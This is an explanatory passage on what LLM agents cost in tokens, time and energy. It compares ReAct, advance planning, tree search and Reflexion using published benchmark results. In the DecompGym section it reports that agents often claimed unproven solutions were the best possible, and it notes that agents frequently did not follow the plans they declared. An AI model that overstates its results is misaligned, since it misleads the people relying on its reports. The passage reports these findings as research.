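The formula assumes that every step adds the same amount of text, but in real agents the amount varies. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use by running eight models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, four times per task. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder. All of them ran in the OpenHands scaffold, which passed the full history unchanged from one step to the next.

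On average, a coding task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-step code reasoning problem, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Input made up most of the cost, even with caching. Input was also the vast majority of tokens in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), where agents operating a web browser averaged 17.4 steps per run on one test set and 8 to 12 on another.

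Total input tokens grow quadratically when a scaffold keeps the whole history, although Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to "exponential growth". In the example above, going from 50 to 100 steps multiplies total input tokens by 3.9. Exponential growth would multiply them by 3.9 again for each further 50 steps, reaching about 118 million at step 200, compared with 30 million under quadratic growth.

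To see which tokens cost the most, the team examined the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs. They divided each run into setup, exploring the code, fixing it, checking the fix and closing out. Exploring and fixing took almost two thirds of the steps. In every phase, cached reads were the largest item on average, in both tokens and dollars.

They also traced one 31-step run, in which the cost of cached reads rose steadily and the expensive steps were those that added new content. At the first step, most of the cost was the model's written plan. Later peaks came when the agent opened a file, ran tests or wrote a script. A large test log is therefore expensive when it arrives, and then adds a little to the cost of every later step.

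Bai and colleagues say an output token costs roughly 80 times as much as a cached one. That matches GPT-5's prices, but the ratio for Sonnet was 50 ($15 and $0.30 per million tokens). Their result doesn't depend on the exact ratio, because they calculated the actual cost, but it does depend on cached reads costing a tenth of the input price. With a model whose cached reads are as cheap as Fable 5.2's, the largest item could well be new text or output rather than cached reads.

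### Expensive runs of the same task

Token use varied a lot even when the same model repeated the same task. The largest differences between runs were about 30-fold, but averaged over the 500 tasks, the most expensive of a model's four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. With quadratic growth, a run needs about 1.4 times as many steps to double its token use, and 5.5 times as many to multiply it by 30.

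The extra tokens did little to improve accuracy. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs of a task by cost and compared their accuracy. It rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. When they repeated the analysis with output tokens alone, accuracy fell in the most expensive runs.

Because this compares runs of the same task, differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain the result. But an agent that finds the bug early can stop early, while one that has gone wrong keeps going, so some runs use few tokens because they went well. The comparison shows that a high token count is a poor sign that an agent is making progress, but not that the high-token runs would have done just as well with fewer tokens.

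The agents' behavior supports this reading. In the runs that used more tokens, they reopened and re-edited the same files much more often than in the runs that used fewer. Each repeated view adds another copy of text the model already has, and the model rereads both copies at every later step. Some repetition is sensible, since an agent has to look at a file again after changing it, and the counts don't separate useful repeats from wasted ones.

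Models also differed in how many tokens they used for the same work. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order on the 230 tasks that all eight solved and the 100 that all eight failed, so the difference didn't come from attempting harder problems. On the tasks they all solved, about half of the file actions by the models that used more tokens, such as Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder, were repeats on the same file.

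Most models used more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Failed tasks therefore raise tokens per correct answer by more than they would if they used only as many tokens as solved tasks.

### Predicting the bill

Developers estimated the difficulty of each task in SWE-bench Verified by how long a person would need to do it, but these estimates were a weak guide to token use. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour took fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

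Bai and colleagues then had each agent estimate how many tokens it would need to fix the code. The agent could inspect the code and run the existing tests, but it had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation in actual use. The highest correlation for input tokens was 0.38, from Kimi-K2.

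All the models also underestimated token use, especially for input. Quadratic growth in input would make that mistake easy, because an agent that expects half as many steps as it takes will underestimate its output by half but its input by about three quarters.

Predicting the cost of a task also costs money. For GPT-5.2, the prediction cost less than 6% as much as the task, and for Sonnet 4.5 it cost 32% as much. For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, it cost more than twice as much as the task. None of the models could predict a task's cost precisely, but the better predictors could give a rough warning that a task was likely to be expensive, which is useful for setting budget limits.

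### Shortening the record

Caching makes old text cheaper to reread. A scaffold can also remove some of it by asking a model to summarise earlier steps or by trimming, which usually means replacing old tool results with a short note that they were omitted.

Suppose the agent in the 50-step example pauses after step 25 and condenses its history into a 2,000-token summary. The second half then starts with a context of 4,000 tokens instead of 39,500. Without caching, this cuts the input bill by 43%, including the cost of the call that writes the summary. With cached reads at a tenth of the input price, the saving is 26%, and at a fortieth it is 6%. Caching and summarising remove much of the same cost, so very cheap cached reads remove most of the financial reason to summarise a run of this length.

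Trimming can raise the bill, because the provider can reuse cached text only up to the first change. Suppose a scaffold always keeps the latest ten observations and hides one more at every step. Each change comes ten steps back in the record, so the provider has to store the roughly 15,000 tokens after it again. At 1.25 times the input price, that costs as much as 18,750 full-price input tokens per step. Leaving the record unchanged costs the equivalent of about 9,300 tokens at step 50, when the record is longest. A scaffold can avoid most of this expense by hiding many observations at once and then leaving the record unchanged for a while.

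Shortening the record cuts cost and also helps keep a long run within the model's context limit. *KAIJU* reports that a ReAct agent failed on two of ten computation-heavy queries because accumulated tool results had filled its context.

The agent may later need something the scaffold has removed. It may then have to reopen a file or, with the error message gone, repeat an approach that already failed. A summary can preserve such information, but only if the model writing it correctly predicts what will matter.

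*The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares hiding old observations with having a model summarise the history, using agents on software tasks. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, agents solved 54.8% of tasks with hiding and 53.8% with summarising. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 35.6% and 36.0%. When Gemini ran in thinking mode, the solve rate was five percentage points higher with hiding. Hiding was consistently the cheapest option because it needs no extra model calls.

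Differences of a point or less could easily be chance, so the summaries brought no visible benefit. The researchers infer that the most recent context is often enough for agents that work on software. These agents can usually reopen a file if they need its contents, so forgetting an old observation does little harm. An agent that interviews a customer can't recover a forgotten answer as easily.

Hiding observations also gives written thoughts a use they didn't have in the original ReAct experiments, where the full record stayed in the context. If the agent in the Colorado example writes "the area is the High Plains" in a thought, it can continue after the scaffold removes the article where it found the name. An agent that only acts would have to rely on the name appearing in one of its later commands.

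### Time and energy

Steps in a loop also take time, because the model can't choose the next action until the previous action has returned a result. In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) measured this delay for several kinds of agent, including ReAct, Reflexion and Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which explores several possible continuations before choosing one. They ran Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on Google's cloud platform, with caching on, and tested the agents on HotpotQA, WebShop, HumanEval and a collection of mathematics problems.

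Chain-of-thought prompting takes one model call per request. The agents with tools typically took about nine, and LATS took 71. The website OwnYourAI reproduces some of the team's figures for time and energy, with ordinary chatbot conversations as the baseline:

| Method and model | Accuracy | Seconds per request | Watt-hours per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 70B | not applicable | 6.4 | 2.55 |
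| Reflexion, 70B | 67% | 720 | 348 |
| LATS, 70B | 82% | 306 | 158 |
| LATS, 8B | 80% | 381 | 23 |

With the larger model, a Reflexion request took twelve minutes and used 348 watt-hours of energy, 137 times as much as a chatbot reply. That is enough to run a 1,000-watt heater for about 21 minutes. Repeated attempts account for much of the time and energy, since Reflexion goes through the whole loop again after a failure.

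Tree search was faster than Reflexion with the same model, even though it makes the most calls. This was partly because Kim and colleagues had rewritten LATS to explore branches in parallel, while a Reflexion agent has to finish one attempt before it can learn from it. The small model with tree search also scored nearly as high as the large one, using about a seventh of the energy. The number of calls alone is therefore a poor predictor of an agent's running time or energy use.

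Kim and colleagues conclude that extra computation improves accuracy with rapidly diminishing returns, and they warn of unsustainable demand for electricity. Their comparison between methods is more dependable than their absolute figures, because they used A100 chips, which date from 2020, and large providers can serve requests more efficiently. In *Energy Use of AI Inference*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues argue that many public estimates are too high because they extrapolate from limited tests and ignore the savings possible at scale.

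Newer work supports the comparison with simpler methods. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) tested a direct query to a model against setups with one, two and four agents, on tasks such as writing code and finding security flaws. The direct query used the least energy in most combinations of task and hardware, and the four-agent setup never did. Response times followed much the same pattern.

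Better engineering can recover some of the time and energy. *KAIJU*'s batch mode answered complex queries in 9.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for ReAct. On simple queries ReAct was slightly faster, at 3.6 seconds against 3.9, because it had no plan to draw up first. Providers can also make savings. Each new step of an agent depends on context that the server has already processed, and *KAIROS* (2026) describes a serving system designed around this dependence. The system cut power use by 27% while meeting its performance targets.

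## Planning first, replanning at every step, or searching over possible actions

A ReAct agent rereads a lot of text because it calls the model after every action. An agent could instead write a complete plan at the start and call the model again only after it has all the results. It could also try several actions at each step and continue from the best one, which would use more tokens than ReAct does.

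The differences are easy to count on a small question, such as whether Steven Spielberg was born in a city with more people than Lyon. Answering it takes three searches, for Spielberg's birthplace (Cincinnati), that city's population, and Lyon's population. Suppose the instructions and question take 1,000 tokens, each search returns 400, and the model writes 100 at each step. A ReAct agent makes four model calls, one per search and one for the answer. Over the four calls, it reads 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 tokens, or 7,000 in total, and writes 400.

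### Writing the whole plan first

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that plans before it sees any results. One model call, the planner, lists all the tool calls. Where a tool call needs an earlier result, the planner writes a placeholder such as #E1. A program runs the tool calls and fills in the placeholders. Another model call, the solver, reads the plan and the results and writes the answer.

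The plan for the Spielberg question has four steps: search for Steven Spielberg, use a model to pick out his birthplace from the result, search for that city, and search for Lyon. The second step is needed because a search returns several sentences, not just the name of a city. In total, the agent makes three model calls, which read about 4,000 tokens and write about 400. The saving grows with the number of steps because the solver reads each result only once. With ten independent searches, this agent would read 7,000 tokens and a ReAct agent would read 38,500.

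Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct using GPT-3.5 on six public test sets. ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens on average, and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher. On HotpotQA, ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question and answered 42.4% correctly, compared with 9,795 tokens and 40.8% for ReAct. Much of the difference in tokens came from the worked examples in the prompt. ReAct processed six examples about five times per question, while ReWOO processed its examples once, and they were shorter because they contained no search results. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, both agents had only one example and the reduction was 24%.

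Discounts for cached tokens have since removed part of this advantage. If storing new text costs 1.25 times the input price and rereading it costs 0.1 times, ReAct's input for the Spielberg question costs as much as about 3,600 full-price tokens. That is less than the 4,000 for the advance plan, assuming the plan's calls use different prompts and can't share a cache. With ten independent searches, the plan is still cheaper, at 7,000 compared with 10,750 for ReAct.

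ReWOO can be more accurate than ReAct even though it plans without seeing any tool results. Xu and colleagues read 100 HotpotQA failures from each method and found faulty reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. After a bad search result, ReAct often switched back and forth between two tools, and it ran out of context in 18 cases, compared with none for ReWOO. But unhelpful search results contributed to more of ReWOO's failures, 29 compared with 20. Some of its plans assumed that a result would contain a fact, such as a person's age, that wasn't there.

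The Spielberg plan would fail in the same way if the first result left out his birthplace, because the next search would be useless and the solver would have to guess. The scaffold can then prompt the model for a new plan, but a single round of replanning eliminates the token savings. The agent would read about 10,500 tokens over six model calls, compared with 10,000 for a ReAct agent that noticed the gap and made one extra search.

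Some tasks rule out planning every step before acting. In one ALFWorld task, the agent must find a vase and put it in a safe, in a room with more than 20 drawers, shelves and other places to look. The planner can't know in advance where the vase is, so its plan would have to cover every place.

An advance plan also shows which tool calls can run at the same time. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023) used this to save time as well as tokens in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*. The planner in their system, LLMCompiler, writes a graph of which calls depend on which results. The scaffold starts each call as soon as its inputs are ready, so it would search for Spielberg and Lyon together. If the results require a different plan, LLMCompiler sends them back to the planner.

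On film recommendation questions for which eight searches could run in parallel, GPT-3.5 took 20.5 seconds with ReAct and was 72% accurate. With LLMCompiler, it took 5.5 seconds and was 77% accurate. On 113 questions in which calculations depended on earlier searches, GPT-4 Turbo was right about 89% of the time with either method, but it used 46,000 input tokens per question with ReAct and 9,200 with LLMCompiler.

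### How often to replan

Between a single plan and a fresh decision at every step, an agent can replan at any interval. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe the choice as a comparison of benefit and cost. If c_t is the context at step t and p_(t−1) is the existing plan, the expected benefit of a new plan p_t is

A_plan(c_t) = E[V(c_t, p_t) − V(c_t, p_(t−1))],

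where V is the future reward the agent can expect with a given plan, and E is the average over the plans the model might write. The agent should replan when this benefit exceeds

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

Planning uses tokens and time. Too much planning can waste tokens and also lower performance, because the agent changes course too often.

An agent can't calculate these quantities during a task, so the team varied the planning frequency and measured the results. Their main test was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They ran Llama 3.3 70B without further training, and also trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the game:

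| Agent | Reward | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, never plans | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, plans every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, plans at every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, trained without plans | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, trained to choose when to plan | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The 70B model used more than three times as many tokens when it planned at every step as when it planned every four steps, and it earned less. In a second test, agents had to find their way through a network while seeing only the part nearby. Agents that planned at every step doubled back the most, which suggests that they kept changing their plans. Agents that never planned also doubled back a lot.

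Paglieri and colleagues conclude that each task has an intermediate planning frequency that works best, but their results include exceptions. On the network test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with few or no plans. In Crafter, the untrained 8B model did sharply worse the more it planned. Formatting also affected the results, because Gemini sometimes confused the tag for plans with tags from its reasoning training.

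Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never, so the team trained the 8B model in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by the 70B model, which had planned every two to twelve steps, and then practised through reinforcement learning. The trained 8B model slightly outscored the best 70B agent while writing 85% fewer tokens, but the 70B model had no training on the game. A fairer comparison is with the 8B model that learned from the same games with the plans removed. In that comparison, planning raised the reward from 0.298 to 0.387. With reinforcement learning alone, planning lowered the reward from 0.274 to 0.210.

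When the team penalized planning tokens during training, the agents planned less and scored about the same. Written plans may therefore matter more while a model is learning a task than afterward.

### Trying several actions at each step

Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, turns the ReAct loop into a tree. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted it from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go-playing programs use to choose moves. Each node of the tree is a record of the task up to some step, and each branch is a different next step. The agent repeats six operations until it succeeds or reaches a limit:

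1. Selection: starting from the first node, move to the child with the highest score until reaching a node that has no children.
2. Expansion: sample several next steps from the model and carry each one out.
3. Evaluation: estimate the value of each new node.
4. Simulation: continue from the most promising node in the same way until the attempt ends.
5. Backpropagation: use the outcome to update the value of every node on the path.
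6. Reflection: after a failure, write down what went wrong for later attempts to read.

The score used for selection is

UCT(s) = V(s) + w·√(ln N(p) / N(s)),

where V(s) is the value of node s, N(s) is how often the search has visited it, p is its parent and w is a weight. The first term favours steps that look good, and the second favours steps that the search has rarely tried. For a new node, the value is

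V(s) = λ·LM(s) + (1 − λ)·SC(s),

where LM(s) is the model's own rating of the progress so far, SC(s) is higher if the model proposed the same action several times, and λ sets the balance. When an attempt ends with reward r, the value of each node on its path becomes (V_old·(N − 1) + r) / N, where N includes the new visit.

Suppose w is 1 and a parent has five visits. A child with value 0.8 and four visits scores 1.43, and a child with value 0.5 and one visit scores 1.77, so the search tries the second. If that attempt gets a reward of 0, the second child's value drops to 0.25 and its score to 1.20. The first child now scores 1.47, so the search goes back to it.

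With three candidates at each step, one pass through the Spielberg question takes 24 model calls, 12 to propose steps and 12 to rate them. The agent runs nine searches and reads about 47,000 tokens, nearly seven times as many as with ReAct.

Zhou and colleagues tested LATS with GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions, allowing up to 50 attempts at each. LATS answered 63% correctly, compared with 38% for ReAct with 50 attempts and 32% for ReAct with one. But the agents received feedback on whether each submitted answer was right, and LATS stopped when it found a correct one, so the 63% is the share of questions it solved within 50 checked guesses. Each successful search used about 173,000 tokens, roughly 18 times what Xu and colleagues measured for a ReAct attempt.

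The HumanEval results are more informative because the agent guided its search with tests it wrote itself, and the real tests were used only to grade the final program. GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of the problems with LATS and 68.1% with Reflexion. With GPT-4, the scores were 92.7% and 91.0%, a difference of only about three problems.

Tree search relies heavily on the model's rating of each node. Without those ratings, the HotpotQA score fell from 63% to 37%, about the same as for repeated ReAct attempts. Tree search also has to return to earlier states, which is easy when the agent only looks things up, because the scaffold can give the model an earlier record to continue from. A scaffold can also restore a saved copy of a software project, but it can't undo a sent email. Zhou and colleagues list the need to return to earlier states as one of the method's two main limitations, along with the computation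 it requires.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of tokens that search uses. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the search narrows to the most promising branches as its budget runs down. Models trained to reason can also compare some alternatives before acting. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes this as moving part of the search inside the model.

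### Looking ahead without acting

An agent can avoid resets by having the model predict what each action would do, but the accuracy of those predictions then limits the quality of the search. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the predictions with facts from earlier attempts. After each attempt, the model writes short facts, such as the position of a hole in the ice. The scaffold keeps a fact only if it improves the model's predictions of what happened in that attempt.

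Before each real action, the model proposes several actions, predicts the result of each, and repeats this from the predicted results down to a fixed depth. The value of an action a is

Q(o_t, a) = r′ − λ_step + γ·V(o′),

where r′ is the predicted immediate reward, λ_step is a small charge for each step, o′ is the predicted next observation, V(o′) is the estimated reward from there on, and γ discounts later rewards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q. With four actions at each point and a depth of three, one real action can take up to 169 model calls: 21 to propose actions, 84 to predict results and 64 to estimate final values. Reusing the answers to repeated calls reduces the number.

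In a game where the player must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, this agent earned a total reward of 31.8. A ReAct agent with the stored facts but no lookahead earned 20.2, an agent with lookahead but no facts earned −56.2, and plain ReAct earned −265.2. Most of the improvement over ReAct came from knowing where the holes were. In a crafting game, adding lookahead to the facts made almost no difference.

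On three household tasks, however, the full method averaged between 19.5 and 22.9 points, compared with 4.7 to 15.5 for facts alone and about 12.6 for plain ReAct. These averages are uncertain, with margins of roughly 8 to 12 points for the full method. The paper gives the number of runs as ten in one place and three in another.

### Comparisons on current models

The 2023 results come from models that are now far behind. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared planning styles on three recent models. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved the following percentages of tasks (WebArena's tasks take place on imitation websites).

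| Style | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| ReAct with a plan in its prompt | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
| Fixed plan | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Subgoals given to separate workers | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Several plans carried out, best result chosen | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 |

Putting a plan in a ReAct agent's prompt made little difference, though figures in *Prefix Executability* (2026) imply that it adds only 10% to 13% to the tokens used on customer service tasks. One reason is that the agents often didn't follow the plan. In ALFWorld, the three models completed all the steps in the planned order in only 21% to 27% of runs, and less often when the plan was long. However, leaving a plan can be sensible. The raters who checked the measure of plan-following also agreed with each other only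 modestly.

The fixed plans did surprisingly well in ALFWorld, given that a planner can't know in advance where objects are. The plans averaged only about six steps, so a single step could presumably cover the entire search for an object.

Carrying out several plans gave the best results in two of the three columns, but it also gave the agent more attempts. When Oota and colleagues allowed the subgoal method three retries in ALFWorld, at least one attempt succeeded on 96.3% of tasks. The agent didn't have to recognise which attempt worked to get that score, whereas in the multi-plan method it has to choose one. With a weaker model, Gemma-4-26B, the multi-plan method solved 49.5% of household tasks, while the subgoal method solved 60.0%.

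The team also let each model choose a style for each task. DeepSeek then solved 72.1% of the household tasks, fewer than when it always used subgoals. Even a perfect choice for each task would have gained little over retrying the best single style, so these results give no strong reason to switch styles from task to task.

Training a planner can make advance plans more useful. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), Qwen3-8B followed plans from a trained planner and solved 66% of tasks in a crafting game, compared with 48% using ReAct. In ALFWorld, it solved 45.5%, compared with 38.1% using ReAct, a difference small enough to be chance. Restarting failed tasks with a repaired plan raised the totals to 72.2% and 60.6%, but the ReAct agent had no second attempt.

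### Which tasks suit which style

Detailed advance plans suit tasks whose results are easy to predict. If each step has a 95% chance of going as planned, a three-step plan has an 86% chance of going entirely as planned, but a 20-step plan has only a 36% chance. Planning ahead therefore saves the most tokens on long tasks, where the plan is also most likely to fail. One compromise is to plan a few broad steps and run a ReAct agent within each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes this as a hybrid of the two styles. The subgoal method in Oota and colleagues' comparison is similar, and it performed best among the styles that didn't get extra attempts.

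*MobilityBench* (2026) found that ReAct generally passed more route-planning tasks than planning first did, but used about 35% more input tokens. That is a lot of extra input for tasks that planning first already handles fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 65.8% of tasks when it planned first, so with 35% more input, ReAct would have to pass about 89% to match that method's input tokens per correct answer.

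Planning before acting works better when actions can't be undone, provided the agent knows the rules. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 50 tasks in which a program checked every action. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when models wrote a complete plan in advance, but no agent solved more than 40% when acting step by step, with one illegal action ending the attempt.

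The step-by-step agents could have looked up the full task, written the same plan and then carried it out, but they mostly acted without checking the current state. Illegal actions ended most of the failed attempts. The models had no built-in reasoning, so newer ones might plan more before acting. More elaborate prompting used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear gain.

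How an agent should explore depends partly on how expensive or risky its tool calls are. Tree search tripled the number of searches in the Spielberg example, which is acceptable for Wikipedia but not for a laboratory test. If each real action is expensive or risky, it may be worth making many model calls to predict its result first. If tool calls are cheap, harmless and independent, the agent can make many at once. In WebShop, Kim and colleagues had LLMCompiler open all the products that a search returned in parallel before choosing one. With this method, GPT-3.5 bought the right item 48.2% of the time and took 10.5 seconds, compared with 19.8% and 6.0 seconds for ReAct. LATS, which explored one path after another, took almost 18 minutes.

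## Reflexion: writing a lesson after a failed attempt and trying again

Reflexion uses extra tokens after a failed attempt, to write a lesson and try again, whereas planning and tree search use them during a task. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on household tasks, Wikipedia questions, shopping and programming.

### One trial, step by step

The actor is the agent that attempts the task, for example an ordinary ReAct agent. The evaluator judges each attempt, and can be a language model, a rule or a set of tests. The self-reflection model writes the lessons. It can be the same language model as the actor, with a different prompt. Trial j goes as follows:

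1. The actor works on the task and produces a trajectory τ_j.
2. The evaluator M_e gives it a score, r_j = M_e(τ_j). If the score is a pass, the agent stops.
3. If not, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson.
4. The scaffold adds the lesson to a memory. When the memory is full, the oldest lesson drops out. Shinn and colleagues usually kept one to three, so that the prompt would fit in the model's context.
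5. The scaffold resets the environment, clears the record of the failed attempt and starts trial j + 1 with the lessons in the prompt.

Clearing the record of the failed attempt keeps the next attempt short and may also prevent mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a paper on small models that repeat a call right after it fails, cites a finding by Yang that retries go wrong more often when the failed attempt is still in the context. The programming version of Reflexion clears less, so the actor sees its last program and the test results along with one lesson.

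Adding a lesson takes far fewer tokens than the retry itself. The 50-step run in the earlier example, with a 2,000-token prompt and 1,500 more tokens per step, reads 1.94 million tokens in total. To write a lesson, a model has to read the record once more, which takes about 77,000 tokens. A 150-token lesson, reread at each of the 50 steps, then adds 7,500 tokens to the next attempt. Together, these are about 4% of what an attempt reads. Putting the whole failed trajectory in the next prompt would add 75,000 tokens to every step, or 3.75 million over the run, nearly tripling the retry's input.

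Researchers still use the method in much this form. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gives a ReAct agent two trials. If the first fails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full trajectory in a separate call and writes at most five sentences for the agent to use in the second. The task counts as a success if either trial succeeds, so the result is not comparable with one from an agent that had a single trial.

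### The mug and the desk lamp

In one of Shinn and colleagues' ALFWorld tasks, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp, which in this game means picking up the mug and switching on the lamp. The agent searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, where it saw a mug, a desk lamp and several other objects. It took the mug.

The agent's next thought was that it needed to find a lamp, starting with desk 1. It was already at desk 1, and the command to go there did nothing. It moved on to desk 2, which had no lamp, but it wrote that it had found one. It tried twice to use this lamp, nothing happened, and the trial failed.

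In its reflection, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first in the next trial. In that trial, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp, finishing in three actions.

The diagnosis was partly wrong. The agent took the mug first in the second trial too, so the order of the search wasn't the problem. The reflection helped mainly by recording a fact, the lamp's location, which the agent had seen but overlooked in the first trial. Holt and colleagues' agent stored the positions of holes in the ice in much the same way. The note was useful because the reset put everything back in the same place. In another room, the agent would follow it to the wrong desk.

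### What "verbal reinforcement" means

Reinforcement learning normally changes a model's weights. This takes many attempts, partly because a single score at the end doesn't identify which of dozens of actions caused a failure. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem.

Reflexion updates the agent's memory without changing the language model's weights. Shinn and colleagues treat the model and its memory together as the agent's policy. In the notation used for ReAct, the policy goes from π(a_t | c_t) to π(a_t | c_t, mem), where mem is the list of lessons. They compare a lesson to a gradient, which is used in training to determine the direction in which to adjust the weights, because a lesson also suggests a direction for improvement. They call the method verbal reinforcement because the lessons are text.

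A Reflexion agent can learn something from a single failure, and a person can read the lessons it writes. Developers can use Reflexion with a model whose weights are private. But nothing guarantees that a lesson is right or that the actor will follow it. If the scaffold deletes the lessons, the agent is exactly as capable as it was before it wrote them.

### The 2023 results

With Reflexion, a ReAct agent using GPT-3 completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, or 97%. The evaluator was a simple rule that ended a trial if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions.

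The 97% includes every task solved in any of up to 12 trials, so it isn't comparable to the 71% that the best ReAct prompt achieved in single attempts. An agent that learned nothing but had a 30% chance of success on every trial would also solve almost 99% of tasks within 12 trials. A fairer comparison is with the same agent restarted without lessons, which stopped improving after about six trials and ended 22 percentage points lower. The lessons therefore helped with tasks on which restarting alone kept failing.

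The other results, as percentages of tasks solved, were:

| Test | Model | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ReAct agent | GPT-4 | 39 | 51 |
| HotpotQA, ReAct agent | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26 | 38 |
| HotpotQA, ReAct agent | text-davinci-003 | 30 | 55 |
| HumanEval, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | GPT-4 | 60 | 68 |
| MBPP, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
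| LeetCode, 40 hard problems in Python | GPT-4 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| HumanEval, Python | StarChat-beta | 26 | 26 |

On HotpotQA, the agent tried 100 questions and kept retrying the ones it got wrong until it had failed three times in a row. After each attempt, it learned whether its answer matched the answer key, which an agent in ordinary use couldn't know. Retrying without reflection solved none of the questions that had failed the first time. Zhou and colleagues later found that such retries brought a small gain on the same kind of question.

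The HumanEval agent wrote its own tests and submitted only one final program, so its 91% is a proper pass@1 score. The same approach lowered the score on MBPP, another set of short programming problems, because the agent's tests passed incorrect programs more often than on HumanEval.

### Is the lesson better than the record?

Shinn and colleagues tested whether an agent does better on a retry when it reads a lesson about its last attempt than when it only rereads the attempt. They used HotpotQA with chain-of-thought prompting and supplied the relevant articles so that only the reasoning could go wrong. The agent that read the lesson scored 8 percentage points higher.

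Reflexion also reports a similar test on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust. When the agent saw which tests had failed but wrote no explanation, it solved 60%, no more than with a single attempt. When it also wrote an explanation, it solved 68%. The two results agree, but the gains were only eight questions in the first test and four programs in the second, so neither is strong evidence alone. A lesson is also much shorter than a trajectory, so it would be the better choice for most agents even if the two were equally helpful.

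### Where reflection didn't help

On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving on 100 shopping requests and its reflections weren't useful. The researchers suggest that shopping requires more varied exploration than the other tasks. In ALFWorld, the agent can see which actions are available, and Wikipedia searches don't need precise wording. A shop's search engine can return poor results for an ambiguous request, and the agent then needs a quite different query, which a note that the last one failed doesn't provide.

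Reflection also needs a capable model. StarChat-beta, a small open model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. The researchers conclude that only stronger models can specify useful corrections to their own work.

Newer models still vary widely in how much they benefit from reflection. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents design algorithms that break large optimisation problems into smaller ones. The benchmark covers 972 combinations of model and problem, and the first attempt failed in 119. One retry with reflection solved 94 of the 119, while one fresh attempt solved 67.

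Given up to ten attempts, reflection solved 970 problems and fresh attempts solved 963, but reflection needed fewer retries. It took 176 retries to solve 117 additional problems, or 1.5 each, while fresh attempts took 281 to solve 110, or about 2.6 each. Reflection raised the number of problems Claude Sonnet 5 solved within three attempts from 61 to 78 out of 81, but it didn't help GPT-6 Luna, which solved 75 with reflection and 76 without.

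The type of failure explains much of this. Many fresh attempts failed because the agent claimed that its solution was the best possible without proving it. The judge had already objected to such claims, but only the reflecting agent saw the objection. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed because its solutions weren't good enough, which gives a model less to diagnose. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of reflection and access to the judge's reasons. An agent that read the judge's comments without writing a lesson might have done nearly as well.

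### Keeping lessons for later tasks

A Reflexion agent uses a lesson only when retrying the same task. It starts each new task with an empty memory, so its success rate on first attempts doesn't change. Several later systems keep the lessons so that each one can help with many tasks, but the stored lessons lengthen every prompt.

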